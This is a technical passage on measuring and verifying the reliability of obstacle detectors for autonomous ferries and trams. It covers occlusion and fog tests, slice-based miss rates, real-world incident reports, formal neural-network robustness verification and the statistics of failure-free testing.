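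Dirt on the lens is easier to imitate. *Integrity Assessment of Maritime Object Detection Impacted by Partial Camera Obstruction* (Costa de Oliveira, Carrillo-Perez and colleagues, 2023) used 200 images of a lock in Bremerhaven, showing 672 ships in total. Patches of varying brightness and position covered between 20 and 90 per cent of each ship. The detector's F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms into a score from 0 to 1, fell from about 0.9 without patches to 0.1 with the largest ones.

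Confidence scores also fell. When a patch covered 60 per cent of a ship, correct boxes scored about as low as misclassified ships did in clear images, so a threshold chosen on clear images could discard correct boxes unless a monitor flags the blocked lens and the vehicle responds. The percentages measure how much of the ship is covered, not how much of the lens, and a smear that covers a fifth of a nearby ship could completely hide a distant kayak.

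### How average precision can hide missed kayaks

Average precision counts every object equally. Suppose a test set contains 980 large ships and 20 kayaks, all labelled "vessel", and the detector raises no false alarms. Average precision is then the share of vessels it finds. In clear weather it finds 975 ships and 18 kayaks, which gives a score of 0.993. In glare it finds the same 975 ships but only 8 kayaks, and the score is 0.983. The score drops by only one percentage point, while the miss rate for kayaks rises from 10 to 60 per cent.

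Separate classes would reveal the loss, but small datasets often have too few examples of some classes. Wang and colleagues merged all the objects in SMD into one class because several of the original classes had very few examples. They also found that misses were particularly common among small objects such as fishing boats.

Average precision also does not depend on the threshold the vehicle uses. If fog halves every confidence score, the boxes stay in the same order and average precision does not change. But a kayak that scored 0.8 now scores 0.4, and a ferry with a threshold of 0.5 discards it. A test for a safety case should therefore count misses at the threshold the vehicle will use.

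Many benchmarks report results separately for small objects, as measured in pixels. This mixes small objects with distant ones. In a camera with a focal length of 1,500 pixels, an object of height $H$ at distance $d$ appears $1500\,H/d$ pixels tall. A swimmer's head 30 cm high at 30 m and a barge 6 m high at 600 m are both 15 pixels tall. The harbour ferry from Aalborg, at 3 knots, would reach the swimmer in about 20 seconds and the barge in six and a half minutes. If the test set contains a thousand distant barges and ten swimmers, the score for small objects depends almost entirely on how well the detector finds barges.

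### Detection as a function of distance

A probability-of-detection curve gives the chance that a detector finds an object at each distance. The method comes from materials testing, where inspectors use it to describe how reliably an instrument finds cracks of different sizes. A common form for distance is

$$\text{POD}(d) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu - \ln d}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The detector finds half the objects at distance $e^{\mu}$, and a larger $\sigma$ means that detection fades more gradually.

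In *Real-Time Controlled Safety Metric for Use in Autonomous Systems of Safety Relevance*, Shyshova, Jiang and Söffker (2025) built such curves for a camera, a lidar and a radar on a 110 m cargo vessel in a canal. They then combined the three with a formula that treats the sensors' errors as independent. For each kind of weather, they took the distance at which the combined probability is 90 per cent and calculated the highest speed from which the vessel can stop within that distance.

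| Weather | Distance at 90 per cent detection | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 452 m | 6.36 m/s |
| Rain | 270 m | 5.86 m/s |
| Fog | 221 m | 5.14 m/s |

In one simulation, a vessel entered a bank of fog at its clear-weather speed and needed 83 m to slow to the speed allowed in fog. Over that stretch it could not have stopped within its detection distance, so it would have to slow down before reaching the fog.

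The approach is useful because it turns a measurement of perception directly into a speed limit, but the distances themselves should not go into a safety case. Shyshova and colleagues digitised data from graphs in other publications, so the curves do not describe sensors on a real vessel in a canal. With 90 per cent detection, the vessel would also still have missed one object in ten by the time it had to start braking.

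Requiring a higher detection rate greatly shortens the usable distance. On an invented curve with 50 per cent detection at 300 m and $\sigma = 0.3$, detection reaches 90 per cent at 204 m, 99 per cent at 149 m and 99.9999 per cent at 72 m. The 72 m figure depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve, because nobody will record the millions of encounters needed to check it.

The curve's shape is also doubtful at short range. The formula approaches 100 per cent detection as the distance shrinks, but a drop on the lens or a badly placed camera can hide a person at 10 m. Engineers should therefore count short-range misses directly instead of relying on the curve. For the rest of the curve, materials testers usually quote the point at which they have 95 per cent confidence that the detection rate is at least 90 per cent, which takes account of the number of tests.

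### Objects that were not in the training data

Engineers can roughly estimate how well a detector would perform on an object nobody anticipated by leaving a known object out of the training data and then testing on it. Scherrenburg (2025), in *Maritime Dock Detection using Camera*, did this with docks, which vary a lot in appearance and often blend into their surroundings. He recorded 30,761 frames of eight docks and tested detectors on docks excluded from training. Faster R-CNN reached an mAP50 of 0.85, and the smaller, faster YOLO11n reached 0.69. YOLO11n was less reliable on docks that looked different from the rest, and both detectors performed much worse beyond 100 to 110 m.

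The 30,761 frames come from only eight docks, so the sample size for estimating performance on new docks is eight. If a detector failed on one of the eight, a 95 per cent confidence interval for its failure rate on new docks would run from 2 to 47 per cent, and another 10,000 frames of the same docks would not narrow it.

A tram operator could run the same experiment with wheelchairs, rental scooters and fallen branches, leaving each type out of the training data in turn. This is a harder test than leaving out a single dock, because a detector trained on the other seven docks has already learned what a dock looks like. It can still be too easy, because a detector trained on bicycles may recognise a scooter by its wheels, which doesn't show that it would detect a mattress on the rails.

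Software that looks for the rails, such as RailSafeNet, could fail when snow covers them, even when a pedestrian beside the track is easy to see. A rail test should therefore record separately whether the software detected the person and whether it correctly judged their position relative to the track.

### Dividing the results into slices

An average can hide poor performance in one condition, so engineers divide the results into slices by condition, object size and distance, and calculate a confidence interval for each slice. The next table is an invented example for a tram and pedestrians who are 40 to 80 m away when the encounter begins. The intervals use Wilson's method, a standard one for proportions.

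| Slice | Encounters | Misses | Miss rate | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, dry daylight | 1,000 | 4 | 0.4% | 0.2 to 1.0% |
| Children, dry daylight | 150 | 3 | 2.0% | 0.7 to 5.7% |
| Adults, rain after dark | 120 | 6 | 5.0% | 2.3 to 10.5% |
| Children, rain after dark | 12 | 1 | 8.3% | 1.5 to 35.4% |
| All | 1,282 | 14 | 1.1% | 0.7 to 1.8% |

The overall rate of 1.1 per cent describes none of the four groups well. For children in rain after dark, the data are compatible with a miss rate of one in three. The operator therefore has to record more such encounters, for example with child-sized dummies, or avoid running the tram in those conditions.

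Each row counts encounters rather than frames, but encounters can also depend on each other. If all 120 adults in the third row walked past on the same wet evening, the interval is too narrow, because the data contain no information about other wet evenings. A simple precaution is to record on many days and check how much the miss rate varies between them.

Engineers should choose the slices before they see the results. With 40 slices and 95 per cent intervals, about two intervals will miss the true rate by chance. Engineers who search for bad slices afterwards will find some that are merely unlucky, and merging slices afterwards can hide a bad one.

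Old recordings often lack a measurement of visibility, but their images can be ranked by how much structure they contain. *Towards better data variation in maritime perception datasets* (2025) does this for images from a ferry in the Øresund, using Gabor filters, which respond to edges of a given width and direction. Fog removes edges, so foggy images score low. An empty sea on a clear day might also score low, so engineers should check a sample by eye before they use the ranking as a measure of visibility. According to the paper, the maritime sector has no standard datasets that cover the variety of real conditions, which makes it hard to compare results between ferries.

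### Checking simulated weather against real weather

Synthetic corruption could fill the gaps in such a table, but only if it makes the detector fail about as often as real weather does. Wang and colleagues cite two earlier studies, one on image classification and one on detecting aircraft from the air, as evidence that improvements on synthetic corruptions carry over to real changes in conditions. They still call for tests on the water, where labelled images of real bad weather are scarce.

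Wang and colleagues' results give only weak evidence that real and synthetic fog have similar effects. YOLOv8n retained 90 per cent of its score in synthetic fog after training on SMD, which includes some real fog, against 78 per cent after training on SSAVE. But it retained 95 per cent on SeaShips, where they mention no fog among the original images, so other differences between the datasets may explain the gap between SMD and SSAVE just as well.

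Even a benchmark that reliably predicts which of two detectors will do better in fog may get both miss rates wrong. The ranking is enough to choose between the detectors, but a safety case requires accurate miss rates.

A paired test can check the rate directly. Engineers anchor a dummy kayak at known distances from a fixed camera and photograph it in clear weather and in fog, while an instrument records the visibility. They then add synthetic fog of the same visibility to the clear images and run the detector on both sets. Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 pairs give these results:

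| | Found in synthetic fog | Missed in synthetic fog |
|---|---|---|
| Found in real fog | 166 | 4 |
| Missed in real fog | 16 | 14 |

The miss rate is 15 per cent in real fog and 9 per cent in synthetic fog, so the simulation is too easy. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If both kinds of fog were equally hard, each of the 20 pairs with different results would be as likely to have its miss in real fog as in synthetic fog, and a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4 would occur only about 1 per cent of the time. This calculation assumes that the pairs are independent, so they have to come from several foggy days.

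If the two rates agree at several visibilities, engineers have some reason to use synthetic fog for the values in between. The agreement does not justify using it for fog denser than they recorded, or for fog at night. The comparison also requires a detector that was not trained on the same corruptions, because such training may improve its results in simulated fog but not in real fog. Proofs that cover simulated fog or rain need the same comparison, because they hold only for the formula used in the simulation.

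### Crashes and incidents in service

Vehicles in service meet combinations of weather and traffic that testing has not covered. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers and brakes using cameras while a driver supervises. On 17 October 2024, after four reported crashes, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened a preliminary evaluation of how FSD responds to reduced visibility. On 18 March 2026, NHTSA began a more thorough investigation, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026), which focuses on whether FSD can detect that its own performance has degraded and alert the driver early enough.

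NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's FSD in low visibility covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine incidents, including a pedestrian's death, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA found further crashes in Tesla's responses in which FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla updated the software after the pedestrian's death, but the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes.

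These reports cannot provide a miss rate because they don't include the number of obstacles FSD met in fog, glare and dust. NHTSA also believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting of crashes. A supervising driver prevents some collisions, so perception may fail many times for every crash. Outsiders can check little of this. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that nearly all of the 55 documents on NHTSA's page for the case were fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction. The investigation was still open on 2 July 2026, when NHTSA asked Tesla for more data in a letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

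Jalopnik argues that radar or lidar would have helped, because the conditions that impair FSD's cameras have little effect on either. This is wrong for lidar in fog, since the pulse fades faster with distance than the camera's contrast does. The argument is better for radar, at least for detecting the vehicles ahead, which are large and made of metal. The Potsdam and Emden results give less reason to expect that radar would have detected the pedestrian.

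Automated cars have also caused trouble on and near rail tracks. In October 2025, NHTSA opened a separate investigation of FSD after 58 reports of traffic violations and crashes. Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2025) reported that the investigation would include behaviour at railway crossings. On 7 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi drove onto light rail tracks in Phoenix. IBTimes UK's *Local Films Daring Escape as Waymo Self-Driving Car Hits Train Tracks* (2026) describes the passenger getting out while trains approached from both directions. The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks* lists another case, in which the car reversed through a lowered crossing barrier to get off the tracks.

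SlashGear's *Waymo Car Caught On Video Cruising Down Light Rail Tracks* notes that Waymo did not explain the Phoenix incident. Andrew Maynard, a professor at Arizona State University, pointed to construction in the area and to the tracks, which were less than a year old. If he is right, the cause may have been an outdated map, and a better obstacle detector would not have helped. The Potsdam tram also relied on a map, so a tram operator should test what happens when the map is wrong. The tram's test set should also include a car driving along the rails in daylight, at night and in rain.

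## Proving that a network tolerates a specified change in the image

Tests in simulated fog try a few densities and skip the ones in between. Robustness verification covers those gaps with proofs like the earlier one for a kayak in glare, which hold for every image in a perturbation set, a precisely defined set of changed images. For a network $f$, a photograph $x_0$ and a property $P$, the general claim is

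$$\text{for every } x \in S(x_0):\ f(x) \text{ has property } P$$

Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, define the perturbation set by a type of change and its maximum strength. For rotation of up to 30 degrees, the set contains the photograph at every angle in that range. Because the set is infinite, a verifier (a program that tries to prove that the network tolerates the change) calculates limits on the network's output for the whole set at once.

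A verifier is sound if it never proves a false claim, and complete if it eventually proves every true one. A safety case needs a sound verifier. An incomplete verifier is still useful, but when it finds no proof, engineers can't tell whether the claim about the network is false or the verifier was unable to prove a true claim.

### Calculating the limits by hand

Take a toy detector with two inputs: the brightness of a kayak, $x_1$, and of the water next to it, $x_2$, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). It has two hidden neurons. Each computes a weighted sum and applies a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

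$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad s = h_1 - h_2$$

The first neuron responds to contrast, and the second lowers the score $s$ when the image is too bright. The detector reports a kayak if $s \ge 0.15$. Suppose changes in the light can move $x_1$ anywhere between 0.6 and 0.8, and $x_2$ anywhere between 0.2 and 0.4. Does the detector always report the kayak?

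Interval bound propagation carries the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity through the network. Here $x_1 - x_2$ lies between 0.2 and 0.6, and so does $h_1$. The sum $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so $h_2$ lies between 0 and 0.2. The resulting lower bound on the score is $0.2 - 0.2 = 0$, which is too low to prove the claim.

No image gives a score of 0, because $h_1$ is 0.2 only when the kayak's brightness is 0.6, and $h_2$ is 0.2 only when it is 0.8. Intervals don't capture the fact that both neurons depend on the same brightness.

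Linear bounds keep it by expressing each neuron in terms of the inputs. The first neuron never receives a negative sum, so $h_1 = x_1 - x_2$ exactly. The second may be on or off. If its sum $z$ ranges from $l < 0$ to $u > 0$, the ReLU never rises above the straight line that joins its two end points:

$$\text{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}$$

With $l = -0.2$ and $u = 0.2$, this gives $h_2 \le 0.5z + 0.1$. Substituting it into the score gives

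$$s \ge (x_1 - x_2) - 0.5\,(x_1 + x_2 - 1) - 0.1 = 0.5x_1 - 1.5x_2 + 0.4$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $x_1 = 0.6$ and $x_2 = 0.4$, where it equals 0.1. That is better than 0 but still below 0.15.

Branch-and-bound removes the remaining slack by splitting the problem at $z = 0$. If $z \le 0$, the second neuron is off and $s = x_1 - x_2$, which is at least 0.2. If $z \ge 0$, the neuron is on and $s = 1 - 2x_2$, which is also at least 0.2. The two cases cover every permitted image, so the claim holds.

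In a real network, thousands of neurons may be undecided, as $h_2$ was, and $k$ undecided neurons can produce $2^k$ cases. The verifier α,β-CROWN won the annual competition VNN-COMP in 2025 and 2026. It uses a graphics processor to compute linear bounds, adjusts their slopes to tighten them, and splits neurons only where the bounds remain too loose. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) observe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the best tools have converged on this combination.

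### Why exact verification is NP-complete

Exact verification of a ReLU network is at least as hard as solving a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, because a ReLU network can encode the puzzle. Solving it means setting true-or-false variables so that every clause in a list holds, where each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or". A proposed solution is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds solutions quickly for every puzzle. Because 3-SAT is NP-complete, such a method would also quickly solve thousands of other hard problems.

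One neuron can represent a clause, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For "a or b or not c", the neuron $\text{ReLU}(c - a - b)$ equals 1 when the clause fails and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the values of all the clause neurons from 1 gives an output that equals 1 only if every clause holds. A second output can be built to equal 0 only when every input is 0 or 1. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether some input makes the first output 1 and the second 0 would solve 3-SAT quickly. Strictly, the NP-complete problem is deciding whether the set contains an image that violates the property.

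*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 100 networks built this way from puzzles with up to 100 variables. Four verifiers solved all 100. NP-completeness means that no verifier can be guaranteed to be fast on every network unless a fast method for 3-SAT exists, but a particular detector may still be easy to verify.

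### From pixel noise to fog

Most verification research uses a set in which every pixel value may change independently by up to $\varepsilon$. This suits an attacker who tampers with individual pixels. Fog changes them all together, and by much more. A common formula for fog is

$$I' = t\,I + (1 - t)\,A$$

where $I$ is a pixel's brightness in clear air, $A$ is the brightness of the fog and $t$ is the share of light that gets through. With $t = 0.5$ and $A = 0.8$, a dark kayak of brightness 0.1 becomes 0.45, and water of brightness 0.5 becomes 0.65. The kayak has changed by 0.35, or 89 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. One VNN-COMP benchmark allows a change of a single step.

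If $\varepsilon$ were large enough to include this fog, no detector could pass. Every pixel could change independently by 0.35, so the kayak and the water could both become 0.3, and the kayak would vanish. Real fog of this density leaves half the contrast.

A better approach is to put the change itself in front of the network as an extra layer. The fog formula can be written as

$$I' = A + t\,(I - A)$$

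For a given photograph, $I$ and $A$ are fixed, so the whole perturbation set depends on one input, $t$. Semantify-NN (2020) uses such layers for changes including brightness and contrast. For contrast $c$ and brightness $b$, the layer computes $cI + b$ and clips the result to between 0 and 1. Two ReLUs can do this, since clipping $z$ gives $\text{ReLU}(z) - \text{ReLU}(z - 1)$. Clipping matters in low sun, which saturates pixels. DeepCert (2021) verifies image classifiers against haze, contrast changes and blur.

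Suppose a verifier proves that a tram's detector finds a pedestrian for every $t$ from 0.5 to 1. In real fog, $t = 0.05^{\,d/V}$ for an object at distance $d$ and visibility $V$, so for a pedestrian 80 m away the proof covers visibility of about 346 m or more. The invented tram limits set earlier allow operation down to 300 m, where $t$ is 0.45, so the proof does not cover the densest permitted fog.

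Like the synthetic fog in the ship detection tests, the formula also ignores distance and applies the same $t$ to the whole image. At a visibility of 346 m, $t$ should be about 0.92 for the rails 10 m ahead, 0.5 for the pedestrian and 0.18 for a building 200 m away. A proof for uniform fog does not include this image. Engineers can correct this by measuring the distance to every pixel with lidar and using visibility as the single input:

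$$I'_p = 0.05^{\,d_p/V} I_p + \left(1 - 0.05^{\,d_p/V}\right) A$$

The brightness of each pixel then follows a curve as $V$ changes, so the verifier has to bound the curve as well as the network. Even this version leaves out drops on the lens and the glow around headlights in fog. A paired test against real fog, like the one with the anchored kayak, would show how much these omissions matter.

### Learning the change from images

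Rain has no formula as simple as the one for fog, but a generative model, a network that produces images, can be trained to imitate the change. In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022), Wu, Tagomori and colleagues place such a model in front of a classifier. The generative model takes a clean image and a short list of numbers that describe the change. The perturbation set contains every image it can produce from that clean image as the numbers vary within a small region.

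GCERT, a framework by Yuan and colleagues, represents rain and fog filters on driving images as directions in a generative model's latent space, where each point is a list of numbers that the model turns into an image. The framework requires that moving in one direction change only one feature, so that adding rain does not also move a car, and that the change be gradual. All the rainier versions of a photograph then lie on a straight line segment.

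A line segment of images is much easier to verify than a ball containing every small pixel change. When the segment passes through a layer of ReLUs, it bends only where a neuron switches on or off, so a verifier can track each straight piece exactly instead of over-approximating it. Yuan and colleagues say this reduces the computation needed for complete verification from exponential to polynomial.

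The representation they call precise covers only the images that the model generates. If the model has learned to draw rain as thin grey streaks, the proof covers only rain that looks like that. An engineer can see what a fog formula leaves out. To find out what a learned model leaves out, the engineer has to compare generated images with real ones from the same camera, in heavy rain as well as drizzle.

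### Moving the camera

A camera that moves by a few centimetres or turns by a degree also changes the image, and on a tram or ferry this happens all the time. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, provide a method for flat objects such as traffic signs and road markings. Two photographs of the same flat surface from different positions are related by a homography, a mapping that keeps straight lines straight but can make parallel lines converge. It takes a point $(u_0, v_0)$ in the first image to the horizontal position

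$$u = \frac{H_{11}u_0 + H_{12}v_0 + H_{13}}{H_{31}u_0 + H_{32}v_0 + H_{33}}$$

in the second, with a similar formula for the vertical position. The nine numbers $H_{ij}$ follow from the camera's focal length, its movement and the position of the surface.

As the camera turns, each pixel's brightness traces a curve. The method samples the curve at several angles and fits straight lines just above and below the samples. Between samples, the curve could still cross one of these lines, so the method uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the brightness can change. If the brightness changes by at most 0.4 per degree and the samples are 0.1 degrees apart, no point between them can differ from the nearest sample by more than 0.02. The method uses such limits to move the lines outwards until they provably enclose the curve. A verifier called VENUS then takes the lines as input.

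Durand and colleagues tested 100 images from each of three datasets. The table gives the percentage of images for which they proved that a classifier's answer stays correct for every rotation between 0 and 5 degrees.

| Camera rotation | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | German traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll (tilting sideways) | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch (tilting up or down) | 5 | 10 | 0 |
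| Yaw (turning left or right) | 25 | 7 | 0 |

They also tested a classifier that tells a pilot whether the runway is visible. They could verify it on only 16 per cent of the test images for movements of 10 cm, and on 1 per cent for rotations of one degree. A small wave could easily tilt the harbour ferry's camera by one degree.

A missing proof in these results doesn't show that a real movement would fool the network. Of the 600 runs on traffic signs, which also included sideways, vertical and forward movements, 178 timed out. The straight-line bounds also admit some images that no camera position would produce. The contrast between roll and pitch is more informative. Training often includes images rotated in the plane, which imitates roll but not pitch, so adding pitched and yawed images to the training data is an obvious next step.

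If the camera only rotates, the formula holds for any scene, so it could apply to a pedestrian in front of a tram after a workshop refits the camera at a slightly different angle. If the camera moves sideways or upwards, the formula holds only for flat surfaces. The track bed is roughly flat, but the formula does not hold for a person standing on it, because they shift against the background as the viewpoint changes.

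### The property a detector must keep

A classifier gives one answer per image, so the property is simply that the answer stays the same. A detector outputs hundreds of candidate boxes, and most of them may change without any harm. What matters is that at least one sufficiently confident box for the obstacle survives. If $s_k(x)$ is the confidence of candidate box $k$, counted as zero when the box has the wrong class or position, the property is

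$$\min_{x \in S}\ \max_{k}\ s_k(x) \ge \tau$$

where $\tau$ is the threshold. Different boxes may do the job in different images. Suppose that as fog thickens, one box's confidence falls steadily from 0.8 to 0.4 while another's rises from 0.4 to 0.7. Neither stays above a threshold of 0.5 throughout, but at every density at least one of them does. A verifier that tried to prove the property for each box separately would fail.

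A detector that reported a kayak everywhere would satisfy this property, so engineers also need a proof or test that covers false alarms. A proof that covers only the network's raw output leaves out non-maximum suppression, which may delete the kayak's box.

### The scale verifiers have reached

The YOLO benchmark in VNN-COMP 2025 uses this property on raw outputs. Kaulen and colleagues describe a version of YOLOv2 with a much smaller backbone, the part that extracts features from the image. The network takes a 52 × 52 pixel image and outputs five candidate boxes for each of 13 × 13 cells, or 845 in total. The perturbation is bounded pixel noise, not fog. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved the property in 66 of 72 cases, and no tool found a counterexample in the other six.

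The next table gives that verifier's results on the 2026 benchmarks closest to perception.

| Benchmark | Input | What may change | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO | 52 × 52 pixels | Pixel noise | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| MetaRoom, indoor objects | 32 × 56 pixels | Camera position or angle | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Learned shift | Digits of 28 × 28 pixels | Slant of the digit | 64 | 8 | 0 |
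| Distance to a vehicle ahead | Generated images of up to 64 × 64 pixels | Distance and four scene variables | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| CCTSDB-YOLO | Two variable inputs | Not described | 11 | 28 | 0 |
| Traffic sign recognition | Up to 64 × 64 pixels | Pixel noise | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Collins Aerospace | 1.2 million values | Not described | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The 93 proofs for MetaRoom are less impressive than they seem because the movements they cover are tiny. Ladner and colleagues give examples of a hundredth of a millimetre and 0.00025 degrees, far less than the vibration of any vehicle.

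A deployed detector is much larger than the YOLO benchmark's network. The YOLOv8 models that Wang and colleagues tested on ships have between 3 million and 68 million parameters and normally take an input of 640 × 640 pixels, about 150 times as many as the benchmark's network takes. Resolution matters because distant people appear small. In a camera image 1,920 pixels wide, with a focal length of 1,500 pixels, a pedestrian 80 m away is about 32 pixels tall. Shrinking that image to a width of 52 pixels would make the pedestrian less than one pixel tall.

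The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters, twice as many as the largest YOLOv8, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Some of those properties allowed only a single pixel to change, so most neurons could not switch on or off. Proofs are hard when the network is large and the change could switch many neurons on or off, as dense fog probably could. The Collins Aerospace network has as many inputs as a colour image of 640 × 640 pixels, and verifiers found counterexamples in all six of its cases. This shows that tools can search a network with a full-size input, but finding one bad image is usually much easier than proving that none exists.

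Training a network to be easier to verify also makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues include classifiers trained this way on CIFAR-10, whose images measure 32 × 32 pixels. One of them classifies 57 per cent of unchanged images correctly, and is provably correct on 35 per cent when pixels change by up to 8 steps out of 255. Classifiers with ordinary training get well over 90 per cent of unchanged images right. If detectors behave in the same way, one trained for verification might miss more pedestrians on a clear day than one with ordinary training.

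### Whether to trust the verifier

Verifiers are large programs and contain bugs. In the main track of VNN-COMP 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner had one such failure, while an early version of a tool called Agate had the most, 955, partly because of a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

The competition can detect a false proof only if the correct answer is known or another tool finds a counterexample. On a benchmark of small vision transformers, one tool reported proofs in all 200 cases, while no other reported more than 123. The benchmark's designers had removed the images for which they could find counterexamples, so the results do not show whether the extra 77 proofs are real. Second place overall went to Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with an AI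 coding assistant. It received no penalties, which is encouraging, but it too could have produced false proofs that went undetected.

In the competition's results, "verified" can mean either proven or only probably true. NNV and n2v can switch to a statistical method that gives only a probabilistic guarantee, and SobolBox concludes from samples that a property probably holds. An assessor should ask which method produced each result and repeat it with a second, independently written verifier. In the long term, the organisers want tools to output proofs that a simpler program can check.

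Even a correct proof may apply to a slightly different network from the one on the vehicle. Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could produce different outputs on different hardware, because computers round numbers differently. Engineers also often convert a network to 8-bit numbers to make it run faster on board. This changes the function it computes, so they should verify the converted version.

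### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing sidesteps the limits of scale by changing what the detector does. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the detector on each and takes a majority vote. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the detector finds the kayak in a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies, where $p$ is more than one half. The majority vote then provably finds the kayak in every image within a distance

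$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

of the original, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The distance is the square root of the sum of squared changes over all pixel values. The proof uses nothing about the network's internal structure, so it works for a detector of any size.

Engineers cannot test every possible noisy copy, so they estimate $p$ from a sample. If the detector finds the kayak in all of 100,000 copies, they can be 99.9 per cent confident that $p$ is at least 0.99993, which gives $R = 3.8\,\sigma$. At 100 images per second, testing these copies takes about 17 minutes for one photograph. The 99.9 per cent applies to each photograph separately, so about one in 1,000 certificates could be wrong.

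The radius is also small in practice. It is about 0.95 with $\sigma = 0.25$, which is strong noise for pixel values between 0 and 1. A colour image of 640 × 640 pixels has about 1.2 million values, so changing all of them by $b$ moves the image a distance of about $1{,}100\,b$. The certificate therefore covers a uniform brightness change of less than 0.001, or about a fifth of one step on a 0–255 scale. Fog at $t = 0.5$ moves the image hundreds of times further than the radius.

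Adding the randomness to the camera's position instead of the pixels gives a more useful guarantee. Durand and colleagues cite a method by Hu and colleagues that does this, but it needs a detailed 3D point cloud of the scene. With either kind of smoothing, the guarantee applies to the majority vote, so the vehicle has to compute that vote in operation. At ten frames per second and 100 noisy copies per frame, the onboard computer would run the detector 1,000 times a second. A detector that has to work on noisy copies may also miss the smallest objects, such as a swimmer's head.

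### What a proof adds to testing

Critics object that published proofs cover small networks, single photographs and a model of fog rather than real fog. The results above have all three limitations. Better verifiers will allow proofs about larger networks, but they will not remove the other two limitations.

Defenders of verification reply that it exposes systematic weaknesses and provides evidence that testing cannot. Durand and colleagues say their results on camera movement expose such weaknesses. This claim is strongest when a verifier produces a counterexample, because anyone can run the network on that image and confirm the failure. The binary networks in the traffic sign benchmark classify between 82 and 96 per cent of German test signs correctly, yet α,β-CROWN found pixel changes that cause misclassification in 36 of 45 cases. An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed these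 failures, but a good search for counterexamples can also find them without attempting a proof.

Whether testing can provide the same evidence as a proof depends on how many conditions vary at once. For uniform fog alone, engineers can test 1,000 values of $t$ in ten seconds at 100 images per second, and a failure hidden between two neighbouring values is unlikely, so a proof adds little. If fog, brightness, contrast, pitch and yaw all vary, 100 values of each make ten billion combinations, which would take about three years to test for each photograph. A proof can cover this whole range. The benchmark on the distance to a vehicle ahead also has five variable inputs, and α,β-CROWN settled 20 of its 21 cases in a competition that allowed about 17 minutes for each. The benchmark's images are tiny, but combinations of a few outdoor conditions look like a better use of verification than ever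 larger balls of pixel noise.

Engineers can also use proofs to help estimate a miss rate by treating each one as a single data point. They would photograph a random sample of encounters in clear weather and try to prove for each that the detector keeps finding the obstacle at every fog density in a stated range. If the fog formula is accurate, the share of encounters without a proof estimates an upper limit on how often some fog in that range would cause a miss. If the 72 cases in the YOLO benchmark were such a sample, the estimate would be 8 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4 to 17 per cent. The safe.trAIn target for regional trains is 1 per cent.

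## Bounding the error rate from data when conditions do not change

A proof about one photograph adds at most one data point to an estimate of the miss rate. Engineers can estimate that rate more directly by running the detector on a random sample of real encounters and counting the misses. The calculation is simple if the vehicle's future encounters come from the same distribution as the sample. Even then, establishing a very low miss rate requires an enormous amount of data.

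### Tests without a single miss

Suppose a detector finds the obstacle in all of $n$ independent demands. A detector with miss probability $p$ has a chance of $(1-p)^n$ of producing such a clean record. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. Confidence of this kind measures how hard the test would have been for an unreliable system to pass (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*), not the probability that the system is reliable.

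The next table applies the formula to the targets set earlier for three kinds of vehicle.

| Vehicle and permitted miss probability | Demands needed without a miss | Operating hours at the assumed demand rate |
|---|---|---|
| Regional train, 1 per cent | 299 | 600,000 |
| Freight train, $1.2 \times 10^{-6}$ | 2.5 million | 30 million |
| Street tram, $5 \times 10^{-9}$ | 600 million | 30 million |

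The freight train and the tram both need $3/10^{-7}$, or 30 million, hours because their targets come from the same hourly limit of $10^{-7}$. A fleet of 100 vehicles, each running 5,000 hours a year, would take 60 years to collect them. The regional train's 299 encounters are few enough to stage with dummies on a test track, provided that staged encounters are as hard as real ones.

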